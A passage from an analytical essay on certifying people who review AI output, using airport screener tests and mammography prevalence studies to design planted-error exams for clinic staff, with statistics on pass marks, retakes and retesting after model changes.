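| Target | Found without extra displays | Found with extra displays |
|---|---|---|
| Letter in 80% of the extra displays | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Letter in 20% of the extra displays | 66.9% | 69.9% |

Only the first gain was significant for the group as a whole. After each extra display, half the students found out where the target had been, and these students also got better at spotting the less practised letter. False alarms stayed below 2%, so the students weren't simply reporting more targets.

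The benefit is probably less narrow than these experiments suggest. The researchers chose shapes with no features in common, whereas a screener who practises on one pistol will presumably recognise many others. They also added one extra display for every three ordinary ones, far more than an airport could tolerate.

Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection at airports that had introduced TIP than at airports without it, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. The United States classifies its TIP performance data, so outside researchers can't check how much American screeners improve or which threats they still miss.

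Another approach is to teach people what harmless objects look like, so that anything unfamiliar stands out. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted items and could then search simulated bags effectively. The method is promising for unforeseen threats, but the participants weren't professional screeners.

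Screeners may still miss a threat that is in the library if it hardly ever appears. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a phone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. A larger library covers more types of threat but gives screeners fewer chances to practise on each.

### Why a test full of weapons overstates performance

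CASRA, a Swiss maker of screening tests, puts prohibited items in half the images of its standard test by default and calls this ideal for statistical purposes. *X-Ray Competency assessment tests for X-ray screeners* (CASRA, 2019) describes the test as suitable for official certification under the European rules. An even split lets a short test yield reasonable estimates of both misses and false alarms. But real weapons are rare at airports, so the test does not reproduce the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets when they are rare.

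The best evidence that it affects professionals at work comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. The researchers spread them over nine months, so the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session of about three hours. The last two rows below are calculated from the published rates.

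| | Ordinary work, about 1% with cancer | Test session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.2 | −0.3 |

As a certification exam, the test session would have predicted 120 missed cancers in every 1,000, but the radiologists' ordinary work implies 300. Seven of the 15 cancers missed at work were visible enough that all six radiologists found them in the test session.

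The criterion moved in the same direction as in the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled. The higher d′ suggests that the radiologists may also have been better at telling cancer from healthy tissue in the test, though the difference in false alarms was not significant. Factors other than rarity may have contributed, since the radiologists knew they were in a study and read the cases in one sitting. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because the radiologists had more reason to try hard when they believed a real patient was waiting. A cleaner experiment would be almost impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer.

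Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness in newly trained airport screeners, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners searched five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many weapons. Their detection improved in that set and stayed better in the fifth, when weapons were rare again. A short session with many weapons at the start of a shift might therefore help.

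But the benefit may come with more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work that tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. The only one that raised detection, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also raised false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting planted cases did not improve sensitivity over the simpler measure of having two people screen each case. Unlike a second reader, though, planted cases reveal how many targets each person misses.

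### What the American mammography rules certify

The federal rules for physicians who interpret mammograms contain no such measurement. According to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a physician needs a medical licence, at least 60 hours of medical education in mammography, and either certification in a suitable specialty or at least three months of formal training in reading mammograms. Chan Robles' copy of the regulation, *21 C.F.R. Subpart B*, adds that at least 15 of the education hours must fall within the previous three years. Most candidates must also interpret at least 240 examinations under direct supervision in the six months before they qualify.

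To keep the qualification, physicians must interpret 960 examinations over 24 months and earn 15 continuing education credits over 36 months, according to a summary by the American College of Radiology (ACR). At least six of the credits must cover each imaging method the physician uses.

The regulation in eCFR also requires physicians to have at least 8 hours of training in any imaging method they haven't previously trained in before they interpret its images independently. For example, a physician trained only on ordinary two-dimensional mammograms needs 8 hours of training in tomosynthesis, which builds a picture of the breast in thin layers. The requirement doesn't include a test at the end of the training.

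| | European airport screener | American airport screener | American mammogram reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| To qualify | Theory test or interview, practical test and image test | 40 hours in class, 60 hours on the job and a test | 60 hours of education and, for most, 240 supervised readings |
| To continue | 6 hours of image practice every 6 months, or TIP on the job; new tests at least every 3 years | Proficiency review every year | 960 readings per 24 months and 15 credits per 36 months |
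| Evidence of missed targets | Image test and TIP results | Operational tests and TIP results | None required for the qualification |

When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed the detailed rules, it acknowledged in the Federal Register (1996) that no national standard or continuing competency test existed for interpreting mammograms. Inspectors could verify hours and numbers of readings from documents. Separate rules require clinics to follow up abnormal readings and compare them with biopsy results, but no physician has to reach a particular detection rate.

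Reading 960 mammograms in two years provides little experience of cancer. At the 0.3% rate in the hospital that Evans and colleagues studied, those readings would include about three cancers, and the 240 supervised readings would include, on average, fewer than one. Physicians who also examine women with symptoms would see more. But someone who read only the minimum number of screening mammograms would need about 35 years to see as many cancers as Evans and colleagues put into their test.

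A physician's own record is therefore an unreliable measure of their detection rate unless they read far more mammograms than the minimum. Someone could meet every requirement and still miss 30% of cancers, or follow wrong AI suggestions as the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did. The 8-hour requirement probably wouldn't help with AI either, because it covers new imaging methods, not software that analyzes existing images.

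### What would work for AI users

Employers could test AI users the way airports test screeners, by planting errors in the users' ordinary work, and they could attach the same consequences to failing. In the United States, a screener who fails an operational test stops doing that task until retrained, but a physician who misses most of the errors in AI drafts can keep approving them.

Requiring training before someone uses new equipment independently would also make sense for a new AI model, but the requirement would be harder to meet. If a supplier replaced its model four times a year, 8 hours of training each time would add up to 32 hours a year, or about four working days. It would also be harder to decide what to teach, because nobody may yet know which errors a new model tends to make. By the time most physicians adopt a new imaging method, specialists can show them what cancer looks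 like on it.

Airports can build a lasting library because the threats they screen for, such as pistols, are known and don't change when the airport buys a new scanner. No list of AI errors could be complete. A system might invent a cardiologist's approval, omit an allergy, misdescribe a court decision or write code that doesn't check who may edit a profile. The next version may stop making some of these errors and start making others, so an old library could test people on mistakes they will never meet. If Becker's result with letters also applied to text, lawyers who practised only on invented cases might get no better at noticing a real case that doesn't support the argument.

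A screener's target is also somewhere in the image, even if a laptop partly hides it, whereas the evidence that an AI system has made an error is often in another document. It would therefore not be enough to teach people what correct output looks like, as the novices learned to recognise harmless objects.

Ordinary X-ray images come without recommendations, so traditional screener tests can't show whether someone would defer to a wrong one. That may change as airports adopt software that detects prohibited items automatically. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026) is planning a concept paper on TIP for such software. Its experts will have to decide whether a projected pistol should always trigger the software's alarm. If it does, the test will never show whether the screener can find a pistol the software has missed.

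## How an examination for AI users could be built and kept current

An airport can test its screeners on thousands of stored weapon images, but today's AI certificates mostly rely on short sets of questions. OpenAI (2025) launched its AI Foundations course in December 2025 and promised graduates a certification verifying that they have "job-ready AI skills". The company aims to certify 10 million Americans by 2030.

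OpenAI's free Academy gives a badge to anyone who completes a course and scores at least 80% on its assessment. The company states that these badges are not certifications. The AI Foundations course covers reviewing AI output, but OpenAI describes the assessments as a way to check understanding, which suggests that they test knowledge.

A separate programme, OpenAI Certified, is open by invitation to organisations with business or education subscriptions. OpenAI says some of its assessments use role play, which can produce a score and an AI-written summary. Role play can test how someone uses the tool, and an examiner could plant a mistake in it, but the help pages for the two programmes do not mention planted errors, a detection rate or a false alarm rate. OpenAI also plans to validate skills through "real work signals". Whether that would help depends on the signals. A record of how often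 someone uses ChatGPT, for example, would not show which errors they let through.

Other suppliers mostly set multiple-choice exams, which ITPro's *How AI certification can help employees climb the career ladder* lists at $99 to $200. Even when a question shows a faulty draft and asks what is wrong with it, candidates know from the wording that the draft contains an error.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) produced *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It lists seven elements of responsible use, the last of which is education and training. DHInsights (2025) reports that this means both general AI literacy and training for the particular use. In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certificate, but it goes to the hospital and does not certify individual nurses as competent.

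| Scheme | What earns the credential | What it assesses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Academy badge | A course and 10 to 20 questions | Knowledge |
| OpenAI Certified | A final assessment, sometimes with role play | Knowledge and, in role play, use of the tool |
| Google Generative AI Leader | 50 to 60 multiple-choice questions, valid for three years | Knowledge |
| Joint Commission certificate | Governance, safeguards, monitoring and education | The hospital's arrangements |

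AI 2030 (2026), an organisation that promotes responsible AI, says there is no widely accepted way to compare such credentials, or to show that people can evaluate AI output in real settings. It has an interest in saying so, because it is launching a benchmark to fill that gap. The benchmark will rely on surveys of course providers and employers, who seldom know how many errors a worker has missed.

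### The standard for certifying people

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for organisations that certify people. Its third edition appeared in March 2026, and IAS (2026), which accredits such organisations, describes a 36-month transition period. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026) defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results. By that definition, someone who can explain hallucination but sends the false blood-thinner message is not competent to approve drafts.

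The standard governs how the certifier works and leaves the content to each scheme, so it sets no detection rate for AI users. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft of the new edition, gives the detailed requirements, some of which may have changed before publication:

- The certifier analyses the job to identify its tasks and the competence that each one requires.
- Different sittings of an exam are comparable in content and difficulty.
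- The people who decide whether to certify a candidate have not trained or examined that candidate.
- The certificate states what the holder is certified to do, any conditions or limits, and an expiry date.

Under the draft, a certifier that also offers training must eliminate or minimise the resulting threat to its impartiality. An AI company that sells the tool, teaches the course and awards the credential has a further conflict of interest, because a hard exam on its model's errors would draw attention to them. Outside partners can reduce the problem. OpenAI says the testing company ETS is among those helping it with the quality of its certifications.

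### An examination for one clinic

Suppose a clinic wants to certify the 50 staff who approve AI-drafted replies to patients. The examiner starts by defining the task. Staff read a patient's message and the draft, with the patient's record available, and then send the draft, correct it or pass it to a colleague. They have about two minutes for each draft. A draft counts as wrong if it contradicts the record, or if it misstates or omits something that would change what the patient does, but not if it is only clumsily worded.

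Next, the clinic needs real errors from the system it uses. Complaints and corrections are the easiest source, but they contain only errors that somebody noticed, so an exam built from them would probably be too easy. A better method is to draw drafts at random and have clinicians check every statement against the record. If 5% of drafts are wrong, the clinicians will have to check about 800 to find 40 errors. They could find errors faster by running the system on old messages that are likely to confuse it, such as one from a patient who stopped a medicine last month. The errors would still come from the system, so candidates could not learn to recognise the kind an examiner invents.

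The drafts meant to be correct need the same scrutiny. If the examiner assumed that 160 unchecked drafts were all correct, about eight would contain errors, and the best candidates would lose marks for finding them. Two clinicians should therefore judge each draft independently, and the examiner should drop any they disagree on. The exam will then be somewhat more clear-cut than the job, where some drafts are debatable.

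Candidates check a mixture of right and wrong drafts with everything they would have at their desks, including the record, any warning colours on the screen and any second AI system the clinic allows. The time limit should also match the job, because a candidate who catches 90% of errors with ten minutes per draft may catch far fewer with two.

The examiner scores detection and false alarms separately and asks for a reason with each rejection. Reading thousands of short reasons is slow, but software could do some of it. Clerc and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark their pupils' written answers after comparing it with human markers on about a tenth of the answers. Agreement among the markers was 0.752 with GPT-4o included and 0.740 without it, where 1 means perfect agreement. The draft of ISO/IEC 17024 permits such uses of AI if experts validate the outcomes and people oversee the AI.

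To find out whether its course made staff better at spotting errors, the clinic could train a random half of them, examine everyone, and then train the rest. Fifty people may be too few, though. If staff detection rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and each person judges 40 errors, the clinic would need about 45 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70%. With 25 in each group, it could reliably detect only improvements of about 13 points or more. To detect smaller ones, several clinics with the same system would have to pool their results.

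A second exam some weeks later would show whether the benefit lasts. It needs new errors, because candidates may remember the old ones. The two exams must also be equally hard. The examiner can split the collection of errors at random into two versions and give half the candidates version A first and the other half version B. The scores will then show whether one version is harder.

### How many errors a test needs

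A short exam passes many people who should fail. Let D be a candidate's true detection rate, n the number of wrong drafts and m the pass mark. If all the errors are equally hard and the candidate catches each one independently of the others, then:

chance of passing = the sum, for k from m to n, of C(n, k) × Dᵏ × (1 − D)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If the pass mark is 8 out of 10, a candidate who catches 60% of errors on average has about a 17% chance of passing. That is the sum of the chances of catching exactly eight errors (12.1%), nine (4.0%) and all ten (0.6%).

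| True detection rate | Passes with 8 of 10 | Passes with 32 of 40 | Passes with 36 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 38% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 68% | 59% | 8% |
| 90% | 93% | 98.5% | 63% |

The first two exams both have a pass mark of 80%, but when the exam contains 40 errors, the weakest candidate hardly ever passes and the strongest hardly ever fails. A longer exam does little for a candidate who catches exactly 80% of errors. If the clinic wants to be fairly sure that everyone who passes catches at least 80% of errors, it has to raise the pass mark to about 36 of 40, and then more than a third of the candidates who catch 90% will fail.

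Retakes make short exams even weaker. Someone who catches 60% of errors has about a 42% chance of passing the ten-error exam within three attempts, compared with about 2% for the exam that requires catching 32 of 40. The same problem affects quizzes. OpenAI draws each Academy assessment from a bank of 50 questions and lets people who fail try again with a new selection. A learner who knows the answers to 30 of the 50, and neither guesses nor learns anything between attempts, would have a 14% chance of passing a ten-question version on the first attempt and a 36% chance within three. With 20 questions, the first-attempt chance falls to about 2%.

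The clinic also needs enough correct drafts to measure false alarms. With 40 correct drafts and a limit of six false alarms, a candidate who wrongly flags 10% of correct drafts on average would stay within the limit 90% of the time, and one who wrongly flags 30% would do so only about 2% of the time. If the pass mark for detection is 32 of 40, a candidate who catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct drafts would pass both parts of the exam about 89% of the time.

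Real errors vary in difficulty, and people who miss one omission may miss them all, so the true chances will differ from these. The examiner should report results by type of error when the exam includes enough of each type. Otherwise a candidate could pass by catching every invented approval and almost none of the missing allergies.

### Realism against length

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so ideally errors would be as rare in the exam as they are on the job. The table shows how long such an exam would take if each candidate had to judge 40 errors and spent two minutes on each draft.

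| Share of drafts that are wrong | Drafts in the exam | Time per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 20% | 200 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 5% | 800 | about 27 hours |
| 1% | 4,000 | about 133 hours |

If 1% of the drafts contained an error, the exam would take more than three working weeks. Shortening it to 200 drafts would leave only two errors, far too few to judge anybody.

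A workable compromise is to measure skill and vigilance separately. An exam in which a fifth to a half of the drafts are wrong can show whether candidates are able to find errors when they look, and errors planted in ordinary work can show whether they keep looking. The examiner should also vary the share of wrong drafts between sittings and keep it secret, because a candidate who knows that exactly half are wrong can change doubtful answers until half the drafts are marked wrong.

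The exam could be spread over several weeks. If the clinic added eight test drafts to each candidate's work each workday, a candidate could review 200 in five weeks and would find it hard to stay unusually alert for that long. The employer would have to set aside time for the test drafts, or they would lengthen the queue and change the working conditions the exam is meant to reproduce.

### When to test again

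The Google exam's certificate lasts three years, a long time for a certificate about a particular model. A 2023 UK government article, *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains*, notes that more detailed certifications may have shorter useful lives. The article discusses products and services, but the same is true of a person's detection rate on one model's errors.

Models now change within months, so errors collected in spring may be ones that an autumn model seldom makes. For *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) chose the original questions in May and June 2026. At least one of five models, including GPT-5.5, had to answer each question wrongly at least once in four attempts. By November, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the finished set correctly on a single try. This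 doesn't measure how much models improved, because a question could enter the set after a single failure by the weakest of the original five.

The remaining errors are also erratic. The average for the five best models fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and four related versions of a question. Staff who have seen a model answer a question correctly therefore can't assume that it will answer the next similar one correctly. Examiners should store the faulty drafts as well as the messages that produced them, because running the same message again may produce a correct draft.

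A model that is better overall can still be worse at a particular task. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, found that stronger models generally did better, but GPT-6-Astra trailed Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colours. These two models come from different companies, so the comparison is most relevant to an employer who switches supplier. All the models tested had trouble counting, with accuracy between 4.6% and 27.5%. Neither benchmark tested drafts of medical messages, but a clinic whose system also reads photographs or scanned forms would have good reason to include counting and colour errors in its exam.

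The clinic could renew certificates after a fixed time, after each model change, or based on how well staff catch errors planted in their daily work. The figures below assume 50 staff, an 80-draft exam, four model changes a year and one planted error per person in each of 45 working weeks.

| When staff face test errors | Staff time per year | What the clinic could overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Every two years | about 67 hours | The effect of up to eight new models |
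| After every model change | about 533 hours | Attention that slips between exams |
| Once a week during ordinary work | 75 hours | One person's weakness, for several months |

Testing after every change takes a lot of work, and preparing new material adds more. If clinicians spent five minutes checking each of 800 new drafts, one collection would take about 67 hours of work, or twice that if two clinicians judged each draft independently. Clinics that use the same system could share this work, but errors that depend on one clinic's records would still need local checks.

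The clinic doesn't need to repeat the full exam after every update. It could first run the new model several times on the old exam's messages to see which errors persist, and check a fresh sample of drafts for new ones. If the errors look different, the clinic could test ten randomly chosen staff, which takes about 27 hours, and recall the other 40 only if the group's detection rate has dropped. This would catch a change that affects most people, but might miss one that affects only a few.

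An examination can't be kept current if the supplier replaces the model without telling anyone. Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that hospitals arrange for suppliers to tell them about changes that might call for an unplanned performance check. The guidance concerns the tool's performance, but the same notice could trigger a check on the people who review its output. A clinic would need a contract that commits the supplier to giving this notice.

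Fixed dates for re-examination are still useful as a backstop, because skills can fade even when the model doesn't change. Under the draft of ISO/IEC 17024, each scheme sets its own interval, but its reasons should take account of changes in technology, the risk from an incompetent person and any monitoring between exams. A clinic that tests its staff with planted errors every week could therefore justify a longer interval than one that doesn't.

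### Planting errors safely

Planting errors each week gives the clinic the most realistic evidence, and at a low cost. Over four weeks, the 50 staff would make 200 judgements, enough to estimate the clinic's overall detection rate to within about six percentage points. Each person would make only four, so the clinic should not suspend anyone for missing two errors.

Planting errors is much more dangerous here than at an airport, where missing a projected image of a pistol can't hurt anybody. A planted sentence telling a patient to stop a blood thinner could cause a stroke if it reached the patient. The software must therefore hold every planted draft after the staff member presses "send", reveal the error and discard the message.

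That safeguard fails if somebody acts before pressing the button. A nurse might phone the patient, copy the false approval into the record or mention it to a physician. The safest method is to invent the patient too, with a full record but no working telephone number, and to keep that record out of bills and statistics. At the end of each day, a second person should confirm that every planted draft has been withdrawn. If the clinic can't guarantee this, it should keep planted errors out of live work and use a separate exam. Armed forces should likewise confine false target recommendations to exercises.

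Staff should know that the clinic plants errors in some drafts, but not when. Knowing this may lead them to flag too much, so a clinician should recheck a sample of the drafts without planted errors that staff reject.

### Drilling for the exam

Once a certificate affects people's jobs, courses will teach whatever the exam contains. This can be useful, because candidates who practise comparing a draft with the record are practising the job. It becomes a problem when they memorise particular errors, or learn that the exam always contains invented approvals and never a wrong dose.

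A small question bank is easy to memorise. Someone who takes three 20-question exams drawn from a bank of 50 will have seen about 39 of the questions. If the clinics jointly built a library of 400 errors and drew 40 for each exam, a candidate's second exam would repeat about four errors from the first. Kelly and colleagues had the same problem with AI models and published only about a fifth of their questions. Examiners could publish a sample so that candidates know what to expect, and keep the rest secret.

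Random selection also makes copying harder. In the French study, each pupil received six exercises drawn from twelve, in random order, so that neighbours would rarely be working on the same one.

### Who gets the blame

A certificate could also help employers and suppliers shift responsibility to the user. After a patient is harmed, the hospital could say that it employed certified staff and the supplier could say that a qualified person approved the message, which would leave the nurse who sent it with the blame.

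This would often be unfair, because overreliance does not depend on the user alone. Ibrahim and colleagues trace it to the model, the system around it and the user. For example, the screen may give no sign of uncertainty and make approval effortless, and an organisation that treats the system as authoritative suggests to staff that they don't need to check it. Training also can't give staff more time, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that skilled professionals may accept plausible errors when they lack the time to evaluate them.

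A single miss does not show that a certified person was careless. If 5% of 1,000 drafts are wrong and the staff catch 80% of the errors, ten wrong messages will reach patients even though everyone performed at the certified standard. The hospital chose that outcome when it accepted the pass mark and the system's error rate, and it should be held responsible.

The certificate can limit the problem by stating the conditions under which the holder passed, such as two minutes per draft with the record available. ISO's draft already provides for conditions and limitations on a certificate. If the hospital halves the time, the certificate would no longer apply, and the hospital could not rely on it after an accident.

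Operators may be better protected with an exam than without one. Courts already hold lawyers responsible for invented citations, whether or not anyone has measured how well lawyers catch them. Exam results would show how often competent people miss a particular kind of error. If 45 of 50 certified staff fail to notice that a draft leaves out an allergy, it would be hard to blame the one whose patient was harmed, and the clinic would know that it needs a different safeguard, such as software that displays allergies beside every draft. For this to work, the clinic would have to record results by type of error and let staff see them.

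### Keeping people from useful tools

An exam also keeps out some people who would have used the system well, either while they wait for a sitting or because they fail by chance. Patients may then get slower replies. The harm is greatest when the system is more accurate than the people who check it, because restricting access to certified users could then prevent more correct decisions than it protects. A small clinic would struggle most, since it has few staff to spare and can't spread the cost of an error library over many candidates.

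ISO's draft bars certifiers from restricting access through undue financial or other limiting conditions, and requires them to accommodate candidates' specific needs within reason. For example, a nurse with impaired vision who uses screen-reading software at work should have it in the exam, and as much time as the job allows. But a certifier can't avoid the expense of finding real errors and paying experts for the time they need to agree on them.

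The clinic can reduce the burden by requiring the exam only where a wrong message could do serious harm and a person could realistically catch the error. Staff would need a certificate to handle replies about stopping a medicine, but not replies about parking or opening hours. Staff who have not yet passed could still draft replies with the system if a certified colleague approved the risky ones. The pass mark also affects the burden. If all 50 staff truly caught 90% of errors, about 18 of them would fail the first attempt with a pass mark of 36 out of 40, but only about one would fail with a pass mark of 32.
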